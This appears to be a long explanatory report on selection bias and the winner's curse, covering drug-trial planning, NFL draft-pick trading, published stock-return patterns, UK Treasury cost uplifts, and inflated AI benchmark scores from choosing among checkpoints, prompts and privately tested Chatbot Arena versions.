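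This is probably the best available evidence on whether planning improved, and it suggests little improvement. It isn't conclusive, because companies may have enrolled more patients while turning to drugs with smaller effects. The data also contain few trials that companies could have planned after Kirby and colleagues' 2012 paper, since a large cancer trial takes years to plan, run and publish.

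Success rates across the industry changed little over a similar period. BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, calculated that 58.1 percent of Phase III programs between 2006 and 2015 moved on to an application for approval, compared with 57.8 percent between 2011 and 2020. The two periods overlap by five years, so the comparison would understate any change. The rate could also have stayed flat despite better planning if companies were taking on harder diseases.

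*Patient-reported outcomes and target effect sizes in pragmatic randomized trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 117 trials that tested treatments under everyday conditions and whose sample sizes were based on outcomes reported by patients. In 46 of them, the researchers gave no reason for the effect size they had assumed. The most common reason given, in 31 trials, was a pilot study, which is usually small and therefore noisy. In 72 trials, the researchers allowed for patients dropping out, so adjusting a sample size for a predictable problem is common. These were not specifically drug-company trials, however, and companies may plan more carefully.

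Recent guidance suggests that drug developers still need to be warned about selection bias. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* recommends using effect sizes from Phase II data to plan Phase III, which is sensible only if planners then discount them. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) warns against failing to do so, with an example in which researchers find a hazard ratio of 0.65 and conclude that 500 patients will be enough for the next trial. The true ratio is 0.92, so the trial fails and people conclude that the first result did not replicate. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* reports from first-hand experience that planners mostly use fixed estimates of a drug's effect and that these tend to be far too optimistic.

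### Phase III as a compulsory check

Regulators normally require a new trial before approving a drug, which can stop a company from acting on an inflated early estimate even if it planned badly. A Phase III trial tests that estimate independently as long as the final analysis uses only Phase III data, as in the programs that Erdmann and colleagues model. Acquirers and oil companies have no equivalent test, because they discover the value of what they buy only after paying for it.

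This protects patients better than it protects companies. A company that overestimates a drug's effect pays for a failed trial if the drug is useless. If the drug works, the company may still abandon it because the trial was too small. *Opportunities and challenges of implementing Pharmacogenomics in cancer drug development* reports that more than half of cancer drugs tested in Phase III fail to show a meaningful benefit, and that inadequate effectiveness accounts for 57 percent of the failures. It adds that large companies can absorb at least part of the loss, but a single failure can be disastrous for a small one.

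Phase III removes the selection bias from Phase II but introduces a smaller one, because companies seek approval for the drugs that succeed. Sherry and colleagues found that the new treatment was very likely to be at least slightly better than the alternative in all 216 trials that claimed it was superior. But only 114 of those trials showed at least a 90 percent probability that the true hazard ratio was below 0.80, a common standard for a benefit that matters to patients.

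Demanding stronger results in Phase III might reduce false successes but would require larger trials. In The ASCO Post's *New study aims to measure success of phase III oncology trials*, a researcher named Shen calls this impractical and recommends rethinking how sponsors choose which drugs enter Phase III.

### Small companies that keep weak drugs going

In a 2004 working paper, the economists Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet developed a drug successfully. The young companies were more likely to advance a drug from Phase I, the first safety tests in people, to Phase II. Their drugs then had less promising Phase II results and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

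The pattern was stronger among young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, since doing so might end the company, whereas managers with several drugs could drop one and continue with the others. If that is right, teaching managers about selection bias would not help much, because they have reasons to continue even when they know a drug is weak.

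Overconfidence could produce much the same pattern. Managers who believe too strongly in their drug would also keep going for as long as their cash lasted, and young companies may attract such people, so the results can't easily separate the two explanations. Poor incentives at small companies also can't explain all the optimism in Phase III, because Gan and colleagues found that sponsors expected too much whether or not industry had funded the trial. Academic researchers don't lose their company when a drug fails, though their careers and grants may depend on the drug.

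Bankruptcies are unlikely to eliminate the problem, because investors keep founding new companies around drugs whose early results looked good enough to attract money.

### AstraZeneca's 5R framework

AstraZeneca has published the best-known before-and-after figures for a single company. After poor results in 2005–10, it reviewed its past projects and reorganized its research in 2011 around five requirements, the 5Rs: the right target in the body, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patient and the right commercial potential. Its managers also tried to encourage "truth seeking", with more rigorous and quantitative decisions about which drugs to continue.

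The share of AstraZeneca's drug candidates that completed Phase III after being selected for development rose from 4 percent in 2005–10 to 19 percent in 2012–16. According to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), an executive vice president of the company led the research behind these figures.

Most of this improvement must have come from something other than better planning of Phase III. If half of AstraZeneca's Phase III drugs had succeeded in the earlier period and all of them in the later period, the overall rate would have risen only from 4 to 8 percent. The rest of the increase would have had to come from earlier stages, where companies lose most of their drugs.

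The framework also changed many things at once. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about animal testing, lists changes in how the company chose targets, predicted doses, selected patients and assessed safety. The company's earlier analysis had found that more than half of its terminated projects ended because of safety problems. Better safety screening could therefore have raised the success rate considerably, even if no one corrected inflated estimates of effectiveness.

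Easier projects may have contributed too. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that the framework was still unproven on less familiar biology. Choosing well-established targets may be a sensible response to failure, and it can reduce selection bias indirectly because a company knows more about how similar drugs have performed. But a company can do this without discounting its Phase II results.

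*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* reports that the company's productivity was below the industry average in 2005–10. If that was partly bad luck, its results would probably have improved without any reform. In addition, a drug takes about ten years to get from discovery to approval, so many of the drugs that finished Phase III in 2012–16 must have started before the framework existed. The company could have applied stricter rules to their later stages, but it had already chosen their targets.

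One reason to think AstraZeneca became more skeptical of its own early results is its record in the earlier period. According to BioCentury, it brought more drugs into late-stage development than the industry average, but they failed at a higher rate, as would be expected if it accepted Phase II results too readily. A company that became more demanding would send fewer drugs to Phase III, and a larger share would succeed. It would be choosing drugs better, but a higher threshold doesn't make the estimates that pass it more accurate. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.45 raises the average passing estimate from 0.42 to 0.53, while the drug's true effect remains 0.30.

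More recent results look good but are inconclusive. AstraZeneca (2025) announced 16 positive Phase III trials in a single year, which it called unprecedented. But a company that runs more trials will usually have more successes and more failures, so the number of successes alone doesn't show whether the success rate improved.

### Probability-of-success forecasts at GSK and Novartis

Two other large companies have described methods that deal with selection bias more directly. In 2018, Crisp and colleagues at GSK reported that calculating assurance had become routine there, and gave examples of it influencing trial design and the decisions of the boards that fund trials. This is evidence of a lasting change in how a company makes decisions, which a published warning cannot provide.

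How well GSK's method corrects for selection depends on where its range of plausible effects comes from. Crisp and colleagues emphasize the role of experts, whose judgments the company turns into a probability distribution. Experts who know how similar drugs have turned out may be skeptical enough. Those who have just seen an exciting Phase II result may instead center their range on it, and the calculation would then give their optimism a more precise form without correcting it.

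In 2022, Hampson and colleagues at Novartis described a method that relies less on judgment. It combines a drug's Phase II data with industry-wide success rates and allows for differences between the Phase II and Phase III trials. Companies can add expert opinion or outside data where necessary. Hampson and colleagues contrast this with the common practice of starting from the same rates but adjusting them subjectively for each drug. Starting from industry-wide rates is an outside view of the kind Kahneman and Lovallo recommended, and it pulls an unusually good Phase II result toward what normally happens.

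Neither company's paper is a before-and-after study, so there are no figures to compare with AstraZeneca's. A change in success rates would not be the best test anyway. A company that has learned to correct its estimates may still run a trial with a 40 percent chance of success if the drug would be valuable enough, so its success rate could stay low.

A better test would compare the probabilities that a company assigned before its Phase III trials with the share that succeeded. If its forecasts averaged 70 percent but only 58 percent of its trials succeeded, it would need about 70 independent trials before the gap reached twice its standard error. A company that completes 20 trials a year would have enough in less than four years, or somewhat longer if several of them tested the same drug.

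## Before-and-after studies where the date of the warning is known

Football teams, stock investors and British civil servants each received a warning on a known date, so researchers can compare what they did before and after. These comparisons are cleaner than those for oil companies, because oil prices jumped two years after their 1971 warning, or for drug developers, who heard their warnings gradually over decades. In the football, investor and civil service cases, though, selection bias is mixed with other errors.

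### Football teams and early draft picks

Teams in the National Football League (NFL) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, starting with the team with the worst record. Teams often trade picks, which shows how much they will give up to choose earlier. *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League*, a working paper Massey and Thaler circulated in April 2005, argued that teams give up far too much.

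Selection bias arises here because a team's first choice is usually the player its scouts rated highest. A team that shrank its ratings toward the average would see smaller differences between players and give up less to move up in the draft. Massey and Thaler also expected overconfidence and the winner's curse to make teams give up more for early picks, so their results don't measure selection bias alone.

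The version of the paper that a journal published in 2013, *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2012), estimates the price of each pick from 313 trades between 1983 and 2008. The first pick has a value of 1, and the nth pick has a value of:

price of pick n = exp(−0.146 × (n − 1)^0.698)

This puts the 10th pick at 51 percent of the first and the 32nd, the last in the first round, at 20 percent.

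They then compared these prices with what the players turned out to be worth:

surplus = value of performance − pay

The value of a player's performance is what an experienced player with a similar record would earn when free to join any team. The NFL caps each team's total spending on players, so a team that saves money on one player can spend it on another. The average surplus, meaning performance value minus pay, was $1.02 million a season for first-round players and $1.17 million for second-round players. Teams paid about four times as much for the first pick of the draft as for the first pick of the second round, yet the first pick produced less surplus.

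In a simpler test that leaves out money, Massey and Thaler examined 8,526 possible swaps of one first-round pick for two later ones at the going rate. The team that traded down would have gained an average of 5.4 starts per season (games in which its players were in the opening lineup), generally without getting fewer all-star players.

Duquette and Cebula, in *The Economics of the NFL Draft*, object that Massey and Thaler used flawed data, but their own estimates support Massey and Thaler's main point. *Redefining the draft pick valuation in the National Football League* (Hadley, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Duquette and Cebula value the last pick of the first round at about 50 percent of the first pick. Its own estimate, measured by games played, is 56 percent. Neither figure accounts for the lower pay of later picks, which makes those picks better value still.

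A more serious objection is that the high prices could be rational if teams mainly want a chance at an elite player. *The Loser's Curse and the Critical Role of the Utility Function* (Brill and Wyner, 2024) reached this conclusion after finding that the prices persisted in data from 2013 to 2023. Massey and Thaler had tested a version of this idea by doubling the value of the seven or so best players each season, and surplus still rose through the first round. But if Brill and Wyner are right, teams that ignored the warning had little to correct.

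### Whether the price of picks changed

Most NFL teams negotiate trades of draft picks using a table known as the Chart. Mike McCoy, a part-owner of the Dallas Cowboys, compiled it in 1991 from recent trades, and it spread as Cowboys staff moved to other teams. It showed what teams had been giving up for picks, which may differ from what the picks were worth.

*Exploring the Evolution of the NFL Draft Pick Trade Market Over Time* (Nathanson, 2023), a student paper, extended the price estimates to 2023. It included trades of future years' picks, which tends to raise the estimates for later picks, so prices in the table are best compared within each study. The table shows prices as percentages of the first pick's price.

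| Study | Years | 10th pick | 32nd or 33rd pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massey and Thaler | 1983–92 | 44 | 16 |
| | 1993–2000 | 45 | 17 |
| | 2001–08 | 59 | 25 |
| Nathanson | 1983–94 | 71 | 35 |
| | 1995–2004 | 60 | 26 |
| | 2005–14 | 72 | 36 |
| | 2015–23 | 64 | 30 |

Early picks became relatively cheaper in the 2000s, which Massey and Thaler consider consistent with slow and insufficient learning. Nathanson saw no immediate effect of the 2005 paper, but looked for turning points in ten-year averages, which would make even a sudden change look gradual. Prices were flatter in the decade after the warning than in the decade before, but the data can't show whether the paper contributed or an earlier trend continued.

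Teams then began to give up more for early picks again, possibly for a good reason. A 2011 labor agreement sharply cut the pay of top picks. Spielberger's *Have NFL teams changed the way they value draft picks in trades?* reports that the first player chosen in 2010 had $50 million in guaranteed pay, and the first in 2011 had $22 million. Lower pay leaves teams more surplus, so even a team that had learned from the paper should have given up more for early picks than before. Massey and Thaler thought the effect was small, because the cuts mainly affected the first three to five picks.

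Teams seem to have kept using the 1991 Chart after both the warning and the new pay rules. Spielberger examined 278 trades from 2011 to 2020 and found that the two sides of a trade differed by an average of only 26 points on the Chart, where the first pick is worth 3,000. Teams that priced picks by surplus would probably have abandoned the Chart when pay changed so much.

A team can profit from this by trading down. On the Chart, the 10th pick is worth 43.3 percent of the first, and the 20th and 48th together are worth 42.3 percent, so trading the 10th for the other two looks fair. On a newer chart that Spielberger helped create from data, the 10th pick is worth 61.1 percent and the other two together are worth 84.0 percent, so the team that trades down gets 37 percent more than it gives up.

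Lapré and Palazzolo conclude in *Does Draft Currency Promote Competitive Balance?* (2024) that most teams still used outdated values between 2002 and 2021. The New England Patriots, the strongest team of the period, started with the least valuable set of picks. After trading, they had more draft value than 21 other teams, measured on a flatter scale, according to Vanderbilt Business' *Does the NFL Draft Actually Promote Competitive Balance?* (2024). Some teams evidently traded well, but a well-run team may win for many other reasons, and the Patriots' success began before the 2005 paper.

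### Investors and published stock-return patterns

Finance researchers often report that some characteristic of a company, such as a low share price relative to its earnings, predicts which shares will do well. They test many characteristics and tend to publish the most striking results, so some of the published returns are due to luck. Investors can also trade on a result once it is published, which should move prices until the opportunity shrinks.

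McLean and Pontiff (2013), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate these two effects. The final version, published in 2016, covers 97 predictors. For each one, they tracked a portfolio that bought the shares predicted to have higher returns and bet against those predicted to have lower returns. The table applies their average results to a strategy that originally earned 1 percent a month.

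| Period | Monthly return | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' original data | 1.00% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.74% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.42% | 58% |

The middle period works like a held-out test. If luck had inflated the original result, the return should drop as soon as the original data end. Some investors may already have seen a draft and begun trading, which would lower returns further. The 26 percent drop is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the researchers' selection bias, apart from sampling error. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading by investors who learned from the publications. McLean told Fortune (2012) that this trading brings prices closer to fundamental values.

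The estimates are somewhat fragile. The 2013 draft used 82 predictors and found falls of about 10 and 35 percent. The part that McLean and Pontiff attribute to publication changed less, from 25 points in that draft to 32 later. They also found that returns held up better among shares that are expensive or risky to trade, as one would expect if trading caused the decline.

Later research also found that luck explains only a small part of the original returns. In *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Chen and Zimmermann (2020) estimated that correcting for selection lowers the returns of 156 published strategies by only 12 percent.

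The role of publication is more doubtful. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere can read the same journals, so reading about a pattern isn't enough to make it decline. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep the patterns from declining in other countries.

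In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted past returns. These ratios later lost about half their predictive power, much like the published predictors, although most had never been the subject of a paper. Investors may have found some of the patterns themselves, and trading also became cheaper and faster. McLean and Pontiff's comparison can't fully separate the effect of publication from these broader changes.

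Even if publication caused the whole decline, the investors who had mispriced the shares may have learned nothing, because a few funds with enough money can correct a price by trading against the others' mistake.

### The British Treasury's uplift

In 2003, the British Treasury told government departments to add a percentage to the estimated cost of projects, preferably one based on their own records of similar projects (HM Treasury, *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*). Departments without good records use standard figures from a review by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002).

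| Type of project | Starting uplift to capital cost | Uplift to aim for by contract award |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

The starting uplifts are the average amounts by which past projects exceeded their outline-stage estimates. Governments had chosen to build those projects, often because they looked affordable, so the averages include selection bias as well as optimism and deliberate underestimation. A department can therefore use the uplifts to correct for selection bias without understanding it, but researchers cannot use them to measure how large each cause is.

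The guidance sets no standard adjustment for overestimated benefits, because Mott MacDonald lacked the data. Instead, it asks departments to check how far benefits could fall before a project stopped being worthwhile. A project that looked good mainly because of an inflated passenger forecast could therefore still pass, because only its costs had been corrected.

Flyvbjerg (2004) developed the approach, called reference class forecasting, for the Department for Transport in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. The planner finds comparable past projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and chooses an uplift for the new project based on how much risk of an overrun the department will accept. For a rail project, the uplift was 40 percent if the department accepted a 50 percent risk and 57 percent if it accepted only a 20 percent risk.

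The rule changed official procedures. Defra's *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance*, for example, adapted it for flood defenses, and the Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* still includes a chapter on the original adjustment.

There is less evidence that forecasts became accurate. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that the method predicted the cost and duration of real projects better than common alternatives. But the study did not test what happens when a government makes the method compulsory and estimators can respond. In 2013, a decade after the rule, Britain's National Audit Office considered excessive optimism a persistent problem in government projects. It drew on its past audits and did not compare similar projects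 from before and after 2003.

Such a comparison could easily mislead. Suppose a road is estimated to cost £100 million but would actually cost £144 million, so the standard uplift of 44 percent is right. The table shows, in millions of pounds, how people might respond to the rule.

| Response | Original estimate | Forecast with uplift | Final cost | Cost relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
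| Estimators carry on as before | 100 | 144 | 144 | On target |
| Estimators lower their figures to offset the uplift | 69 | 100 | 144 | 44% over |
| Estimators become more accurate | 130 | 187 | 144 | 23% under |
| Managers spend more because the budget is larger | 100 | 144 | 158 | 10% over |

In the last case, the overrun shrinks from 44 to 10 percent although the road costs £14 million more. An evaluator who sees only final costs and uplifted forecasts could mistake this for an improvement. The original estimates would show whether estimators changed their figures, but the evaluator would still need similar projects without the rule to judge whether the larger budget raised spending.

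Sponsors who want a lower figure can also argue that they have managed the risks. The guidance gives the example of a specialist hospital estimated to cost £100 million. The starting uplift raises the estimate to £151 million, but credit for steps such as hiring experienced contractors lowers it to about £139 million. By the time the government awards the contract, the target is £104 million plus the cost of managing the risks. The guidance requires clear evidence and independent checks before anyone reduces the uplift, because much of the correction depends on judgments about how well the risks have been managed.

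### Why the responses differed

| | Feedback | Can an outsider profit from the error? | Form of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft picks | Within a few years | No | Each team's judgment |
| Stock returns | Daily, but noisy | Yes | Traders' judgment |
| Public projects | Often after many years | No | A rule, with reductions by judgment |

Fast feedback doesn't seem to be enough to make organizations correct for selection bias. Football teams see how their players perform within a few seasons and, unlike most companies, can also follow the players they passed over. They still traded draft picks at rates close to those in a list from 1991.

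The chance for outsiders to profit probably matters more. A fund can bet against an overpriced share without owning it, but nobody can bet against an overpriced draft pick. A team that understands the error can exploit it only by trading such picks away, and the most successful teams rarely own the earliest ones. Massey and Thaler compare such a team to a careful oil company whose rivals overbid. However, the three cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters.

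A rule can change what people do even when nobody profits from the error, but it can also preserve a mistake. The football Chart and the Treasury's uplifts both replace individual judgment with a table of numbers. McCoy based the Chart on teams' past trades, so it repeated their errors, while the Treasury based its uplifts on what projects had actually cost. The uplifts could still become wrong if estimators changed their habits, so the Treasury would need to keep collecting original estimates and final costs to know when to revise them.

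## AI models chosen by their test scores: how large the bias is

An AI lab can check its choices much faster than an oil company or a football team, because it can test the chosen model on new questions and see the results within hours. This speed has let researchers measure selection bias directly, by comparing a model's score on the questions used to select it with its score on other questions. On tests with several hundred questions, the bias is typically around one percentage point, which is often as large as the top model's lead over its closest rival. On tests with a few dozen questions, it can reach ten points.

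### How a lab comes to publish a selected score

A lab that trains an AI model ends up with many candidates for release. It saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model from different stages of training, and may also try different prompts (the instructions that accompany each question) and settings. It tests the candidates and releases the one with the highest score. If it publishes that score, it is publishing the highest of several noisy estimates.

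Suppose a lab tests 20 checkpoints whose true scores, meaning the averages they would get over an unlimited supply of similar questions, have a standard deviation of 1 point. The test adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 points. The highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top-scoring checkpoint about 4.2 points above average. Real differences account for one-fifth of the variance in measured scores, so its true score is on average about 0.8 points above the mean. If the average checkpoint scores 70, the lab publishes a score of about 74.2 for a model that would get about 70.8 on new questions.

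The table shows how the result changes with the number of checkpoints and the noise. The true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point throughout.

| Checkpoints | Noise | Best score, above average | True score behind it, above average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.60 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.70 | 0.45 | 7.25 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

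Noise affects the gap more than the number of checkpoints does. Going from 20 checkpoints to 100 raises the gap by a third, while doubling the noise more than doubles the gap.

### Where the noise comes from

For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the usual formula for the noise in one model's score:

noise = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

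A test with 500 questions has noise of 2.0 points at an accuracy of 72 percent. Some of this noise doesn't affect the choice because the candidates share it. Easy questions, for example, raise every candidate's score. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two scores was usually about the same as the variance of one score. It would be twice as large if the errors were independent, so about half of the variance must be shared. The noise that affects the choice is therefore closer to 1.4 points on this test, and the 2 points in the example correspond to a test with about 250 questions.

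A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. Wang found that this usually adds more noise to comparisons between models than the choice of questions does. A lab can reduce this noise by averaging several runs of the test. On one mathematics test with 500 questions, the noise from the choice of questions was less than half as large as the noise from varying answers. If it were exactly half as large in the example with 20 checkpoints, averaging four runs would cut the gap from 3.34 points to 1.85.

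Labs can estimate some of this noise without training more models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of a training run closely tracks the variation from retraining with a different random start or data order. The developers of the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) applied this method to the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. They then switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full tests where they could, and dropped some tests that were too noisy to guide development. But the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so this method doesn't measure how much scores depend on which questions the test happens to contain.

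### Three sources of inflated scores

Choosing among noisy results is only one reason a published score may be too high. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, and the model partly memorized the answers. The lab may also have trained the model on material that closely resembles the test, which raises its score without improving its wider abilities as much.

Only the first is selection bias, which AI researchers often call the winner's curse. The other two would inflate the score even if the lab trained a single model and tested it once. Two comparisons can help tell the three apart.

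| Source of inflation | Scores of the rejected checkpoints | Chosen model on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among noisy results | Slightly too low on average | Score falls |
| Leaked questions | Too high | Score falls |
| Training aimed at the test | Too high | Score stays high |

Keeping test questions secret prevents leaks but not selection bias. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that the bias comes from sampling noise, which private tests also have.

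*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on training a model to do well on a particular test. The experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained three versions of a model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training material. They compared each version with a competing model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using another AI model as the judge.

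| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's share of wins on ArenaHard but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena, which operates the site, objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts without human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Training aimed at a test can also overlap with leaks of its prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts they received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

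### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured selection bias in 75 training runs with a total of 1,038 checkpoints. For each run, they split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that scored highest on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the half used to choose it. On the other half it scored only 0.05 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero, so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

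In a typical run, the best checkpoint's measured score was 3.5 points above the worst's, but the researchers couldn't reliably identify a checkpoint that was better than the last one. Using about 300 questions to choose instead of 32 improved accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points, but the chosen checkpoint still did no better than the last one. It also did no better in 12 new runs on commonsense questions, even with 1,024 questions for choosing. These were fairly small models with little additional training, so a lab with more varied candidates might gain more from choosing among them.

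The bias can be much larger when the test is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in training language models, describes choosing checkpoints with a 36-question test. When the team retested them on 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points. Luck alone would produce a drop of about that size if a team chose among 5 to 20 equally good checkpoints with accuracy near 50 percent, and the checkpoints shared half of the variance in their scores. The team's favorite version was still the best of its family on the larger test, but its lead on the small test had been mostly noise.

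Choosing among prompts creates the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for good prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and method. However, the reference value assumes that the user picks almost at random from a shortlist of prompts, only slightly favoring those that scored higher. Part of the gap is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and the others.

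Zhang and colleagues also split the questions ten times, each time choosing the best prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. The usual method of choosing and scoring on the same questions gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. This difference is a better measure of selection bias, and it is close to the 1.3 points that Chang and colleagues found for checkpoints.

Even a bias of this size can affect decisions. A user comparing a tuned prompt with the default may see a gain where there is none, because only the tuned prompt's score was selected as the best of many.

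### Leaders of public rankings

Public rankings add another round of selection, because readers pay most attention to the model at the top. Xu and colleagues estimated the resulting bias for 14 tests. For SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, they repeatedly drew a random sample of about 270 tasks, found the entry that scored highest on it, and compared that score with the entry's score on all 500 tasks. Their estimate of the bias is the average difference, scaled down because the full test is less noisy than the samples.

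| Test | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Top score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 |

The two largest corrections are for tests with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom also has few tasks (114), but its correction is small because one model was clearly ahead of the others.

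The top score on SWE-bench Verified is an estimated 0.9 points too high. It would be about 4.9 points too high if all 173 entries were equally good and their errors were independent. The estimate is lower because many entries are too weak to reach the top by luck, and because the entries tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

A bias of 0.9 points still matters to a lab that wants to announce a record. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Two entries shared first place in the February 2026 snapshot that Xu and colleagues analyzed. The researchers estimated that each of the two had only about a 30 percent chance of coming first on a new set of tasks, and that the test could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

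To check the method, they ranked the entries on half of each test's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The leader's average scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. The bias is larger here than on the full tests because half a test is noisier. The correction covers only selection among the published entries. If a lab tried 20 versions in private and submitted the best, its score also contains the bias from that choice.

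### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues studied a case where companies did try many versions in private. They examined 2 million votes on 243 models and also collected anonymous matches from the site between January and March 2025. By asking the anonymous models which company had trained them, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. The companies didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

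Both sides of the dispute that followed had a stake in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the operators were defending their own ranking.

A model's Arena score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57 percent of votes that don't end in a tie. When two models are evenly matched, the noise in a score is roughly:

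noise = 347 / √(number of votes)

This comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several versions and publishes only the best score. With 20 versions, that score was about 50 points higher than the score of a single version would have been on average. They give an approximate formula for this gain:

gain = √(true variance + noise variance) × √(2 × ln(number of versions))

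The operators were responding to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they object that the simulation combines real differences between versions with random error, and that a company deserves the higher score if it finds a version people really prefer. When they simulated 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, the gain was only about 11 points. The researchers' own approach implies a similar gain for identical versions, about 14 points when calculated exactly. Their formula gives 17.7 because it overstates the average maximum of so few results.

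The same arithmetic can split the disputed 50 points into quality and luck. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each version received 3,000 votes, noise accounts for 6 percent of the variance, so about 3 of the 50 points are luck. If each received 1,000 votes, about 8 points are luck. The operators are therefore right that most of the simulated gain is not selection bias in the sense used here.

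The ranking may still have been unfair, because a company that can test 20 versions is more likely to find one that Arena voters like than a company that submits one. The operators say any company may test as many versions as their system can handle, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. But Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. A version that wins on the Arena may also be no better at other tasks, as happened in their training experiment.

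The researchers tested the effect of luck on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena's reply is correct, but it doesn't contradict the researchers' point, because ordinary noise produces selection bias when a company keeps only its best score. The margins of about 20 points suggest that each copy had received roughly 1,000 votes. With that much noise, a company that submits two identical copies and keeps the better score gains about 6 points on average.

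New votes gradually remove this advantage. Suppose the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions has a score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. After another 2,000 votes, the error falls to about 6.6 points if the old and new votes count equally. The operators said that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, they planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after its release. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the bias immediately, although the score would be noisier at first.

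### Why heavily reused tests have held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined a worry researchers had before language models, that a decade of choosing models on the same image tests had made the scores meaningless. They collected new images for ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. But models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and the newer models kept their advantage. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that reuse of the test was not the main cause of the drop.

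In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also found little sign of substantial overfitting, or tuning a model to the accidents of one particular test, across more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly against one set of data, but the organizers chose the winner by scores on a separate set that they used only once. Scores on the two sets mostly agreed.

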